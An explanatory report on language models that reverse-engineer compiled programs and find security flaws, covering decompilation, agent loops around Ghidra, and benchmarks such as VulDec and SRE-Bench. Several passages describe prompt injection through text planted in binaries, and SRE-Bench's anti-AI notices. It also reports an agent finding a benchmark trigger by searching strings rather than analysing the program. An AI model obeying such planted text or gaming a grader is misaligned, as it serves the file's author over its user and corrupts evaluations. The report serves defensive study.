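# Language models that find security flaws in compiled programs, and the danger of treating data as instructions

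## Compiled programs and how a language model reads them

Most commercial software is distributed as *binaries*, programs in the compiled form that a processor runs. So are most firmware, the software built into devices such as routers, and much malware. The maker keeps the source code, the text that programmers wrote. Reverse engineering means finding out what a program does from its compiled form alone, and it has always been slow work for specialists. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a good deal of it and find security flaws as they go, which helps both defenders and attackers. But a model has to read a file to judge it, and the file's author may be an attacker. Anything the author put in the file, including English sentences, can reach the model along with the code.

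Much of the software that matters to attackers is available only in compiled form. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) report that 46.5% of the vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws are in products from vendors who do not release source code. They also cite an estimate of about 732,000 new malware samples a day.

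### What compilation discards

A compiler turns source code into machine code. *REFORGE* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) describes four steps in this process for C. A preprocessor prepares the text, the compiler proper turns it into assembly (a readable notation for processor instructions), an assembler turns that into object code, and a linker joins the pieces into one executable file. Each step removes information that human readers need but the processor doesn't.

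Compiling removes comments and variable names, because the processor uses only memory addresses and registers, its few built-in storage slots. It also removes most type information. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on decompiling with neural networks, gives the example of a record of two whole numbers and a list of two whole numbers, which can compile to identical code, so it can be impossible to tell from the binary which one the programmer wrote. Loops and if-statements become jumps from one address to another.

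Compilation preserves a program's behaviour and the data it needs when it runs, such as numeric constants and text strings. For example, an error message has to be in the file for the program to print it, though malware authors often scramble their strings. The names of functions the program takes from shared libraries usually stay too, because the operating system has to look them up.

Compilers also rearrange code to make it faster. They copy a short function into the places that call it (inlining), write out a loop's repetitions one after another (unrolling) and delete code that can never run. Koller and Schmidt compiled 15 small C programs at four levels of optimisation. They could evaluate 220 functions at the lowest level and 132 at the highest.

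Software makers usually strip a binary before shipping it. According to *SK2Decompile* (2025), this typically removes the symbol table, which holds the names and addresses of functions and global variables, and the debugging information, which links machine code to lines of source code. The stripped program runs the same, but the file is smaller and harder for a competitor or attacker to analyse. Stripping seems to hurt language models in particular. Spence and colleagues found that it reduced the performance of the models they tested, while compiler optimisation, which has long made binaries harder for human analysts to read, had little effect.

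Two kinds of tool reverse the translation. A disassembler turns machine code into a list of processor instructions, fairly mechanically. A decompiler reconstructs approximate C-like code. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) dates the first decompilers to the 1960s, when engineers wanted to move programs between incompatible machines. The commercial Hex-Rays Decompiler made C-like output the standard after 2007. In 2019 the US National Security Agency released the code of its own tool, Ghidra, which gave researchers a professional-grade decompiler for free.

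*SoK* (2026), a study of how reliably language models recover source code, describes compilation as many-to-one, meaning that different source programs can produce the same binary. No decompiler, however good, can therefore be sure of recovering the original source code. The realistic aim is readable code that behaves the same way.

### One function in three forms

The first example in MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, is a program that sets aside 20 characters for a last name but never checks the length of the name the user types. A 24-character name runs past the end of that space. The C function below avoids this mistake by checking a name's length before copying it into a 20-character space.

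```c
int store_name(char *dest, const char *src, size_t len) {
    if (len > 20) return -1;    /* name too long: refuse */
    memcpy(dest, src, len);     /* copy len bytes */
    return 0;
}
```

A compiler for ordinary PC processors might turn this into 28 bytes of machine code. The first six, `48 83 fa 14 77 10`, are the length check. A disassembler would print the function roughly like this, without the explanations on the right:

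```
401150:  cmp   rdx, 0x14         ; compare the length with 20
401154:  ja    401166            ; if above, jump to the refusal
401156:  sub   rsp, 0x8
40115a:  call  memcpy            ; copy
40115f:  xor   eax, eax          ; result: 0
401161:  add   rsp, 0x8
401165:  ret
401166:  mov   eax, 0xffffffff   ; result: -1
40116b:  ret
```

The number 20 is still there, as 14 in hexadecimal. So is `memcpy`, whose name belongs to a shared library. The names `store_name`, `dest`, `src` and `len` have gone, and so have the comments. From these instructions a decompiler such as Ghidra would reconstruct something like this:

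```c
undefined8 FUN_00401150(void *param_1, void *param_2, ulong param_3)
{
  if (param_3 < 0x15) {
    memcpy(param_1, param_2, param_3);
    return 0;
  }
  return 0xffffffff;
}
```

This is the same function with the test reversed. "Refuse if above 20" has become "copy if below 21", with 21 written in hexadecimal as 15. The new name is just an address, and `undefined8` stands for eight bytes whose type the decompiler could not determine. Such placeholders are ugly but useful, because they show a reader where the tool's analysis ran out. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) makes this point when it contrasts conventional decompilers with language models, whose tidier rewriting can introduce new symbols.

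Removing the check deletes one line from the source code. In the assembly, the `cmp` and `ja` instructions disappear, and execution goes straight to the call. In the decompiled version, the `if` disappears, leaving only `memcpy(param_1, param_2, param_3)`. The flaw in all three forms is a missing check, which nobody can search for the way they would search for a word.

This gap alone does not prove that the function is unsafe, because the code that calls it may already have checked the length. To find out, an analyst has to trace `param_3` back to its origin and see whether an outsider controls it. The analyst also needs the size of the destination to tell whether a length check uses the right limit. Source code gives that size in a line such as `char last_name[20]`, but in a stripped binary those 20 characters are an unlabelled stretch of memory.

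A flaw can show up in assembly as a single changed letter. If the programmer had declared the length as a signed number, which can be negative, the compiler would have written `jg` where the listing has `ja`. A length of minus one would then pass the check, and `memcpy`, which takes only non-negative lengths, would treat it as an enormous one. In decompiled code the difference shows up as a type, which decompilers have to infer. *ASAP* (2026) notes that human reverse engineers routinely look at both assembly and decompiled code when a binary is difficult. The paper combines the two for a language model, but in a compact form, because raw assembly is far longer than source code and unlike most of what models train on.

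### Flaws, and doors left open on purpose

The unchecked copy is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not allow. An overlong name overwrites neighbouring memory, which generally crashes the program. MITRE warns that it often lets whoever supplied the name run their own code. The error is decades old and still common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks writing outside the intended memory fifth, and SecurityWeek reported that the classic unchecked copy came eleventh on the same list.

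A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when someone finds it. SNIA's *zero-day vulnerability*, a dictionary entry from a storage-industry association, applies the term whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. Google's threat analysts count only flaws that attackers used before a patch was public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 such flaws for 2025, roughly 35% of them memory errors. An unknown flaw that a model finds in a laboratory is a zero-day by SNIA's definition but not by Google's, so counts based on the two definitions aren't comparable.

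A *proof of concept* is an input or small program that shows a vulnerability is real. For the unchecked function, a name long enough to crash the program would be enough.

A *backdoor* is a hidden function that gives access to someone who should not have it. Vendors, not just criminals, add them. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) mentions routers whose firmware contains an administrator password so that the vendor can troubleshoot remotely. Anyone who discovers the password gets the same access. A backdoor can work without any programming error, such as a missing length check, so an analyst who looks only for errors will miss it.

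### Reading a program and running it

Static analysis means studying a binary without running it, as with the toy function above. Dynamic analysis means watching it while it runs. For the toy function, an analyst would run the program under a debugger and type in a long name. A debugger is a tool that halts a program at a chosen instruction and displays registers and memory.

Obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of a program's structure, hinders static analysis. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) cites a finding that two common obfuscation techniques each cut the success rate of decompilation by over 70%. Dynamic analysis can catch behaviour that appears only at run time, such as code that a program downloads after it starts. But with malware it means executing the adversary's program, so experts do it inside a virtual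 machine, a simulated computer they can discard afterwards.

Radey and colleagues reviewed *agents*, language models that call tools in a loop and read each result before choosing the next step. Every agent they reviewed decompiled the binary, and none relied on dynamic analysis alone. Some could run any command the model generated. Radey and colleagues suspect that a cleverly built binary could trick such an agent into running malicious code, though they base this on the agents' design rather than on measurements.

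### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the loop works in OpenAI's coding agent, and agents for reverse engineering follow the same pattern. The agent's software sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool. If it produces a request, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

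Suppose the user wants to know whether `FUN_00401150` is safe. The model requests the function, and Ghidra returns the decompiled text shown earlier, which becomes part of the prompt. The model has no preset sequence of requests to follow. The text shows the length check but not the size of the destination, so the model next requests the code that calls the function, and Ghidra returns more text.

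Several projects connect Ghidra to language models in this way. In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026), the agent could load a binary, decompile its functions one after another and rename them as it worked out their purpose. The new names were saved in Ghidra's database, so an early guess by the model can later reappear in a tool's output. Microsoft's *Project Ire* uses an agent to decide whether a file is malicious, with no prior information about it, and ties every claim to a function, behaviour or artefact that the agent observed. In early tests on Windows drivers, 98% of the files it flagged were malicious, and it caught 83% of all the malicious files.

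A model can process only a limited number of tokens (fragments of text) at once, a limit called its context window, and decompiled binaries are long. Radey and colleagues mention a study of 104 binaries in which each of five models needed between 100 million and 500 million tokens, even after the researchers had removed exact matches between the versions they were comparing. An agent therefore receives only a selection of the material, and it may keep only small parts of that. The sample settings for *OGhidra 3*, a tool from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), allow 2,000 characters for results from the current round of work, 400 for the previous round and 100 for anything older.

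An agent can request the binary's text strings. *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (2026) describes adding tools to a Ghidra connection so that the model could read strings and raw bytes at any address, because without them it sometimes lacked information it needed. Strings may be the best clues in a stripped binary, where an error message such as "name too long" reveals more about a function than a placeholder name such as `FUN_00401150`.

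When a tool returns text, the software appends it to the prompt, so any message in that text reaches the model by the same route as everything else. In Bolin's account, messages from the system and the developer carry more weight than the user's, and a tool's output has its own marking. But the model still receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, and the marking identifies the tool call, not the person who wrote the text.

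Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *When Binaries Talk Back* that a binary's author can shape its symbols and decompiler output as well as its strings. A program doesn't have to use every string it contains, so the author can include a sentence meant only for the model. *Prompt injection* occurs when a model follows text in the material it is processing as if that text were an instruction, which can happen because models have no firm boundary between material and instructions. It can happen even when tools such as Ghidra work correctly and report the string accurately.

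## Searching for flaws in source code, decompiled code and machine code

Source code is normally easier to review than a binary, but the binary is what runs on the customer's machine, so each kind of review can catch flaws that the other misses.

| | Source code | Stripped binary |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The programmers' own | Mostly placeholders |
| Comments | Present, though sometimes out of date | None |
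| Types and sizes | Declared | Inferred, sometimes wrongly |
| Build files | Show the compiler settings and which files go into the product | Missing, though their effects are in the code |
| Change history | Shows past fixes and often the reasons for them | Missing, though analysts can compare released versions |
| The code that runs | Known only if the product really comes from this source | In the file, apart from anything the program downloads later |
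| The compiler's changes | Not visible | Visible |
| Tampering after the source was written | Not visible | In the file, if the analyst recognises it |

Compilers can introduce flaws into programs whose source code looks correct. Petingola (2026), in *Deep Learning-based Binary Analysis for Vulnerability Detection in x86-64 Machine Code*, mentions dead-store elimination, in which the compiler deletes a write to memory that nothing reads afterwards. If a programmer wipes a password by overwriting it with zeros, and the program never reads that memory again, the compiler may remove that write and leave the password in memory.

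Compilation can also make a flaw easier to find. *The Convergence of Source Code and Binary Vulnerability Discovery* (Mantovani, Compagna and colleagues, 2022) describes a flaw in the network analyser Wireshark that released the same piece of memory twice. In the source code the mistake spanned three functions, and two of the analysis tools tested missed it. The compiler had merged the functions into one, and both tools found the flaw in the decompiled code. GrammaTech, which sells a tool for analysing both source code and compiled programs, gives the example of the chat server UnrealIRCd. Its source code hid a dangerous system call behind several layers of macros (abbreviations that the preprocessor expands), but the call was clearly visible in the compiled program.

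An attacker who alters the finished file, or the machine that builds it, leaves no trace in the source code, so reviewers can catch the change only by examining the binary.

### Source-code tools on decompiled code

Many tools already look for flaws in source code, and Mantovani and colleagues tried running eight conventional ones on decompiled code. They used three decompilers and ten known flaws in real programs. Five of the tools need code that compiles, which none of the decompilers produced, so the researchers repaired the output by hand. This took between 90 minutes and 8 hours per program, except for the two largest, where they gave up after 24 hours each and repaired only the functions that mattered.

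The tools made 42 correct detections in the source code and 30 in the decompiled code, including the two in Wireshark that they had missed in the source. False alarms rose by 232% on average. The count of 30 is somewhat generous, because it includes flaws detected in only one decompiler's output.

In the bachelor's thesis *Comparing SAST-Tools and Code Property Graphs and their Application to Vulnerability Analysis*, Nguyen (2025) retested the same ten flaws with seven tools. On average, the tools found about 57% of the flaws in source code, 31% in Ghidra's output and 14% in the output of another decompiler, RetDec. These results are hard to compare with those from 2022, which seem to show a smaller drop, because 43% of the code that Mantovani and colleagues had repaired no longer compiled with current tools and some of the old search rules had stopped working.

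Language models showed a smaller drop in early tests. In *Enhancing Reverse Engineering*, Manuel, Islam and colleagues (2024) gave six models 200 pairs of samples in source and decompiled form. GPT-4's F1 score fell from 0.75 on source code to 0.67 on decompiled code, and Llama 3's fell from 0.45 to 0.33. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of alarms that are correct and recall (R) is the share of flaws found, so a system needs both to be high to score well.

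Some models of that period could barely tell flawed code from sound code. In a separate test on decompiled code, StarCoder labelled nearly every function vulnerable, so it was right about 97% of the flawed functions but only 1% of the sound ones. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

### VulDec: translating the binary first

*VulDec* (Grasso, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) replaces the conventional decompiler with a language model. The system first disassembles the binary. The language model then translates each function from assembly into C, and a second, smaller model labels the result as flawed or safe. The researchers hope that a detector trained on source code will do better on a translation that resembles source code than on Ghidra's output, which contains placeholders and odd types.

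To train the translator, the researchers needed the same functions in both source code and assembly. They started from DiverseVul, a public collection of functions labeled using developers' security fixes. They compiled matching packages from Debian Linux and paired source with assembly by function name. This produced 31,340 functions for PC processors and 28,426 for ARM processors, from 24 projects. About 6% of the functions were flawed. The Linux kernel supplied over 60% of the functions, and a length limit removed about half of the pairs, so the translator learned mostly from short kernel functions.

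The best translator was a small language model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters. Its C code was about 56% similar to the original, measured by how many edits it would take to turn one into the other. Some of its mistakes would matter to a security analyst. For example, a function called `cmp_extents_reverse` compares two items so that a program can sort them. The model swapped the two possible results, so a program using the translated function would sort in the opposite order. Grasso and colleagues attribute the error to the word "reverse" in the name.

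A stripped binary wouldn't contain that name, so VulDec had information that an analyst of commercial software often lacks. The error also suggests a wider risk, since a model that writes what such a function usually contains could add a length check that the real program doesn't have.

VulDec's main reported score is a macro F1 of 0.61, measured on original source code from projects it had seen in training, not on translated binaries. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for flawed functions and the F1 for safe ones. In this test 97% of the functions were safe, so a detector that called every function safe would have scored about 0.49. VulDec's F1 for flawed functions was 0.26.

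The end-to-end test, from assembly to verdict, is more informative. It used 1,077 functions, 29 of them flawed, from three projects that were new to the system. VulDec found about 8 of the 29 flaws and raised around 50 false alarms, for a precision of 0.14, a recall of 0.28 and an F1 of 0.19. This is better than chance, and Grasso and colleagues suggest using the system to point human reviewers to risky code. But because the test included so few flawed functions, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from 0.12 to 0.44.

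When the researchers used Ghidra in place of the translator, VulDec's detector found only about one of the flaws. Flawfinder, a conventional tool that searches source code for risky patterns, found two in VulDec's translations and none in Ghidra's output. But the test put Ghidra at a disadvantage because Ghidra needs a complete program. An analyst would load the whole file, but the researchers gave it single functions that they had reassembled into tiny binaries.

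Decompilation itself seems to have had very little effect on VulDec's detector. Its recall was 0.44 on source code from familiar projects and 0.28 on decompiled code from new ones. When Grasso and colleagues ran the detector on the original source code of the same 1,077 functions, the scores stayed within 0.02, so the drop came from the change of projects. They conclude that the detector had learned the style of its training projects more than what makes code unsafe. The result is therefore weak evidence that decompiled code is as good as source code, because the detector found so few flaws in the source code that decompilation had little room to lower its recall.

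### Classifying machine code directly

Grasso and colleagues also trained a model to classify assembly without translation, but it missed every flawed function. Petingola had far better results with raw machine code, but on a much easier test.

Petingola's system is a neural network built for this one task, not a language model. It reads the bytes of each instruction, and the better of its two versions also uses a graph of the jumps between blocks of code. It discards the constants and addresses inside instructions to keep the number of distinct instructions manageable. For the length check in the earlier example, `48 83 fa 14 77 10`, it would keep `48 83 fa` and `77` but drop the `14`, which is the limit of 20. The network can therefore detect the comparison, but not whether the limit is right.

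The test programs came from FormAI-v2, a collection of C programs written by nine language models. An automatic checker had labelled the programs by examining their possible executions. The best accuracy was 93% for null pointer errors (using a pointer that points to nothing), 87% for out-of-range array indexes and 84% for integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for its storage. The network detects only whether a program contains the flaw, not where it is.

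Half of the programs in each test were flawed, a much larger share than in real software. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 programs were flawed, which is close to the rate in VulDec's test. A detector that was right 93% of the time on both flawed and sound programs would catch 28 of the 30 flawed programs and raise about 68 false alarms.

### Vul-BinLLM: annotating the code first

*VulBinLLM* (Hussain, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Vul-BinLLM, that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to improve the output of a conventional decompiler. GPT-4o renames variables, simplifies the code and adds comments about possible weaknesses, then checks the annotated code for a particular weakness. A database stores its notes on functions it has already analysed, and a queue tracks those still to do, so the system can analyse binaries too large for the model's context window.

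The new names and comments are guesses, though, and GPT-4o reads any wrong ones again in the second pass.

Hussain and colleagues tested the system on stripped binaries from the Juliet Test Suite, a public set of small programs with deliberate flaws. They compared it with LATTE, an earlier system that also uses a language model. For integer overflows, they report an accuracy of 99.3%, against 62.1% for LATTE. For command injection, where outside input becomes part of a command to the operating system, both systems scored about 96.5%.

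Hussain and colleagues' results table lists 240 flawed test cases for one type of weakness, unchecked loop conditions, but 1,218 correct detections by Vul-BinLLM. The accuracy and precision for that type also seem to be swapped, judging by the counts beside them. They evidently did not score the two systems on the same set of files, so it is hard to say how much better Vul-BinLLM is.

### What Juliet cannot show

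VulDec's predecessor, *Can Neural Decompilation Assist Vulnerability Prediction on Binary Code?* (2024), also used Juliet. It describes Juliet as a collection of 64,099 test cases covering 118 types of weakness, with flawed and corrected code in pairs. Juliet is useful for checking that a tool can recognise a type of flaw at all, but each program exists to demonstrate one weakness and contains little else. In real software, a check missing from one function may be in another file, and a reviewer has to pick out one flawed function among thousands of sound ones. A good score on Juliet doesn't show that a system can do this, or how many false alarms it would raise.

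Juliet has also been public for years, so a language model may have seen the answers in training. Some of the answers appear in the programs' function names. Manuel and colleagues labelled test programs of this kind using the words "good" and "bad" in those names, and the names of flawed functions include the weakness's catalogue number. Stripping the binary removes these names, but a model could still recall answers it memorised in training.

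VulDec and its predecessor show how much the choice of test programs matters. The earlier study reached up to 90% accuracy on Juliet, while VulDec had an F1 of 0.19 on flawed functions from new, real projects. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but Grasso and colleagues attribute many of the field's strong results, including their own, to synthetic test programs. FormAI-v2 was meant to be more realistic than Juliet, but its programs are also synthetic.

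### The same flaws in both forms

Several studies have tested one model on the same flaws in source and binary form, including Manuel and colleagues (2024) and VulDec's control experiment, which covered a single detector. The largest such test of more recent models is in *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (Liu, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2026), which used 329 published vulnerabilities in 55 open-source packages. Each model had to pick the flawed function out of five similar ones, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The models did this with the original source code and with Ghidra's output, each with and without a description of the vulnerability and the patch that fixed it.

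| Model | Source, no description | Decompiled, no description | Source, with description and patch | Decompiled, with description and patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 20% | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 18% | 87% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 24% | 88% | 82% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 27% | 16% | 85% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 | 26% | 13% | 79% | 52% |

When given the description and patch, the three strongest models scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on decompiled code than on source code, and the two smaller ones scored 24 and 27 points lower. Without the description and patch, every model was close to guessing, even with the source code, so knowing what to look for made far more difference than having the source. But this help was substantial, because a patch shows the lines that developers changed, which makes the task closer to matching than to finding a flaw.

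Liu and colleagues also had the two smaller models search stripped binaries as agents. Qwen's first choice was right for 3% of the vulnerabilities when it worked alone, and for 83% when it was given a search strategy that Claude Opus 4.7 had written after reading the description and patch. They did not run a comparable search on the source code, and the three strongest models wrote strategies but did not search.

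*Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that a coding agent missed even with the source code. A program reads the number of entries from a file and multiplies it by eight, the size of each entry in bytes, to calculate how much memory to reserve. If the number is very large, the product wraps round to a small one, like an old car's mileage counter, so the program reserves too little memory but still writes all the entries. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the right function. But it dismissed the flaw because it reasoned that the reservation and the writing used the same number, without accounting for the multiplication by eight.

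Zheng and colleagues' system, Veritas, found this flaw in the stripped binary. It traced the number from the file through the program, had a language model examine that path, and then ran the program to confirm the bad write. Veritas found 90% of the out-of-bounds flaws in their benchmark. They chose this example to show why their system is needed, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude Code makes this mistake, but it does show that a good method can sometimes make up for missing source code.

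It is still unclear how much worse a model is at finding flaws in a whole commercial program when it doesn't have the source code. SRE-Bench, a test of how well models understand unfamiliar binaries, showed that skill with source code does not necessarily carry over to binaries. Outside researchers usually can't compare the two for closed products, such as the Windows components that a system called SLYP searches, because they don't have the source code. They can make the comparison with open-source programs, but a model may have been trained on those programs' source code and may recognise a function even after decompilation. These tests could therefore understate the loss in performance for closed software.

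## SRE-Bench: understanding unfamiliar binaries

Spence and colleagues built SRE-Bench so that models could not recognise its programs from source code they had seen in training. Reverse-engineering experts wrote 19 programs for it from scratch and have kept them private. The programs average about 16,900 lines of code, and the work took more than 5,000 hours.

An analyst who receives malware or a closed product usually starts without knowing how it works. Compiling open-source programs for the benchmark would have been much cheaper, but a model that recognises a program doesn't have to work that out. DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory involved in the project, writes that the score then measures memory rather than capability. Coding benchmarks have already had this problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives leaks into training data as one reason for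 abandoning that popular test.

Vetto counters in *ProgramBench Vetted* that a model can't necessarily reproduce a program from memory just because it has seen the source code. The paper describes a test where agents must rebuild public programs that they can run but not read. Vetto's argument seems right, but in reverse engineering a model can benefit from much less than full recall. For example, if it knows that a file is a variant of a familiar compression tool, it already knows what most of the functions are for.

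Spence and colleagues tested this with three compression programs, each compiled in eight ways without added protection. The table shows how many versions each of two OpenAI models fully solved and the average cost per version.

| Program | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Private, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8, $0.90 | 8 of 8, $1.60 |
| Variant of the public tool gzip, about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8, $2.19 | 8 of 8, $2.78 |
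| SRE-Bench's own compressor | 7 of 8, $31.45 | 3 of 8, $24.37 |

The small program was easy even though it was private, so secrecy alone doesn't make a test hard. Spence and colleagues attribute the gzip result to gzip's public source code, but SRE-Bench's compressor also chains several compression methods and adds its own error correction, so it would probably be harder than gzip even for someone who had seen neither. A private program as simple as gzip would have made a cleaner comparison.

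### Five kinds of program

The programs fall into five domains. The experts wrote separate versions in C, C++, Rust and Go for four of them. The firmware has no Go version.

| Domain | Program | What the agent has to do | Binaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | Client for a private, encrypted protocol | Write a program that can talk to the server | 64 |
| Game | Text-based dungeon game with 20 floors | Trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play | 64 |
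| File format | Compressor without a decompressor | Write the decompressor and recover six archives exactly | 64 |
| Malware | Harmless imitation of a malicious program | Write a tool that removes its effects and leaves other data intact | 64 |
| Firmware | Software for an invented, locked-down chip | Gain increasing control of the device | 6 |

Each of the 16 programs outside the firmware domain comes in 16 builds. Eight are unprotected and cover every combination of three choices: whether the compiler optimised the code, whether the names were stripped, and whether library code was copied into the file. The other eight have different sets of protections. Six firmware binaries bring the total to 262. Each binary has six tasks, 1,572 altogether, and a program grades them. A binary counts as fully solved only if the agent completes all six.

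The 262 binaries are based on far fewer designs. For example, the game behaves identically in all four languages, so 64 of the binaries test knowledge of one design.

SRE-Bench measures how well a model understands a program, not how well it finds vulnerabilities, so a model could do well on it and still overlook a missing length check. Spence and colleagues left out later steps, such as writing exploits, to measure understanding separately. The firmware tasks come closest to an attack, but they cover only six binaries.

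The protections are meant to resemble those on commercial software and malware. Some keep the code encrypted until it runs, some detect debuggers, and some replace text strings with misleading ones. Spence and colleagues wrote 44 such techniques themselves, and as far as they know, more than half have no public implementation.

SRE-Bench also tested protecting programs with notices that politely asked AI agents not to reverse-engineer them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 immediately recognised that the notices had no effect on the program, and in one configuration the notice helped the agent locate the protected code. The notices are now off by default. This was a mild test of whether text in a binary can influence a model, because the notices were open requests rather than attempts to deceive it.

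During development, Spence and colleagues had agents look for ways to score without doing the analysis. An early build of the game still contained the internal name of a hidden behaviour as readable text, and an agent found the trigger by searching the file's strings. The experts removed the name and added a check that rejects any build with a similar leak.

### Public and unconstrained runs

Spence and colleagues report results from two settings. In the public setting, models kept any safeguards their makers apply against misuse for hacking. They all ran in the same simple agent software with the same tools, including Ghidra and a debugger, and had a limit of 500 steps and six hours per binary. Vals AI, the testing company that hosts the public leaderboard, reports on its *SRE Bench* page that nearly every run used disassembly and decompilation, regardless of the model's score.

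In the unconstrained setting, OpenAI and Anthropic tested their own models internally, without these safeguards or budget limits. They used their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and allowed four attempts per binary for the main results. Customers cannot use the models in this configuration. The runs included 16,768 attempts and would have cost about $566,000 at token prices.

| Model | Binaries graded, public | Fully solved, public | Solved in one attempt, unconstrained | Solved within four, unconstrained |
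|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 3.8% | – | – |

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its newer model, gives the same figures for Astra and 55.9% for Sol on one attempt, a difference of a tenth of a point. The same row lists 12.5% for Claude Opus 5. That matches Opus 5's score in the public setting, so the row appears to compare OpenAI's models without limits to a competitor's model with limits. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, tested without limits, came much closer to Astra.

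The public percentages leave out runs that produced nothing to grade. This matters a great deal for Astra, which often refused on safety grounds and had no gradable result for any of the games or firmware. Games were its weakest domain in the unconstrained runs, so leaving them out probably inflates its public score. Vals AI counts ungraded runs as failures on its leaderboard. Under that rule, Astra's public score would be 57% and Fable's 23%.

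Sol's score rose from 31.5% in the public setting to 55.8% in the unconstrained one, and it is hard to tell which change was responsible. The public setting's limits on model calls and time are unlikely to explain the gap alone, because Sol's average public run took 196 calls and 88 minutes, well below both limits. The different agent software may also have contributed. Reasoning effort does not explain the gap, because the public runs also used the highest setting, but it did matter within the unconstrained runs, where Sol solved 5.8% of the binaries at medium effort and 55.8% at maximum.

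The wording of a task can also affect the score. When Anthropic added one sentence explaining how the malware clean-up would be graded, Opus 5.5's overall score rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. Some of its earlier failures therefore came from misunderstanding the assignment rather than the binary.

Three of the paper's 12 authors work for companies whose models the benchmark ranks, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Two more are at Google DeepMind, which had no model in the comparison, and one is at Vals AI. An earlier citation on Vals AI's page lists eight authors and omits the three from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that they joined later. Automatic grading leaves little room for favouritism, but outsiders cannot inspect the private binaries and can only ask the team to test a model for them.

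Testing a model also shows it parts of the binaries, so the programs will stay unfamiliar only if the companies keep records of these tests out of their training data.

### Four attempts at the same binary

Astra and Sol both scored lower over four attempts than they would have if their failures were random. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of solving any binary on any attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in four attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. This gives 99.98% for Astra (*p* = 0.88) and 96.2% for Sol (*p* = 0.559). The observed figures were 99.2% and 68.7%.

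Sol's failures cluster on particular binaries. If they had been spread evenly, Sol would have failed all four attempts on about 10 of the 262 binaries, but it did so on 82. Most of these were games and malware. In a single attempt, Sol solved about 94% of the network protocol binaries, 20% of the malware and 12.5% of the games. Extra attempts help much less on binaries that a model lacks the ability to solve.

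Astra's failures also cluster, though it failed all four attempts on only two binaries. It solved 191 binaries every time, compared with about 157 if its failures were spread evenly. Of its 126 failed attempts, 81 were on games. The Rust version was especially hard. Astra solved 36% of its builds in one attempt and 94% within four.

That leaves 69 binaries for which Astra produced both correct and incorrect answers. The 99.2% score counts these as solved because a private grader checked every answer afterwards. A malware analyst with four conflicting answers has no such grader. Picking one at random would give a success rate of 88%, the same as a single attempt. Astra would achieve 99.2% if it, or the analyst, could always identify a correct answer when there was one. Spence and colleagues did not test whether Astra could.

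How hard it is for an agent to check its own work probably depends on the task. An agent that has written a decompressor can compress some files and see whether the decompressor restores them. The game's hidden behaviours give no sign when a player triggers them, so an agent can't check them just by playing.

### Protections, names and optimisation

Spence and colleagues measured the effect of the protections by comparing protected binaries with unprotected ones that were otherwise built the same way. In the public setting, the protections cut Sol's average from 4.69 to 2.50 tasks out of six and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra's average fell by only 0.10, although each task it completed cost about 1.5 times as much on protected binaries.

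The test conditions probably explain much of Fable's collapse. In the unconstrained runs, Claude Mythos 5.1, its less restricted counterpart, solved 53.9% of the unprotected binaries and between 50% and 53% under each set of protections. Sol fell further in those runs, from 63.5% to between 44% and 50%. These protections could therefore hinder an attacker or defender with fuller access to a model much less than the public results suggest.

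Removing names hurt the weaker models most. The four weakest lost between 50% and 71% of their score on stripped binaries, while Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 lost between 10% and 15%. Astra's score barely changed, from 5.39 with names to 5.36 without them.

Compiler optimisation and copied-in library code made almost no difference to the four strongest models' scores, but weaker models lost between 17% and 41% of their scores on optimised code.

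Spence and colleagues conclude that current agents rely on names more than on reasoning about a program's instructions. DAPLab goes further and suggests that agents match patterns instead of reasoning about what the program means. The results fit this explanation for the weaker models, but not for Astra, which did no worse without the names.

The small effect of optimisation is also weak evidence that models don't follow what the code does. Optimised code is tedious for a person to follow, but a model that can read thousands of lines in seconds may not be slowed down much, even if it does follow the code.

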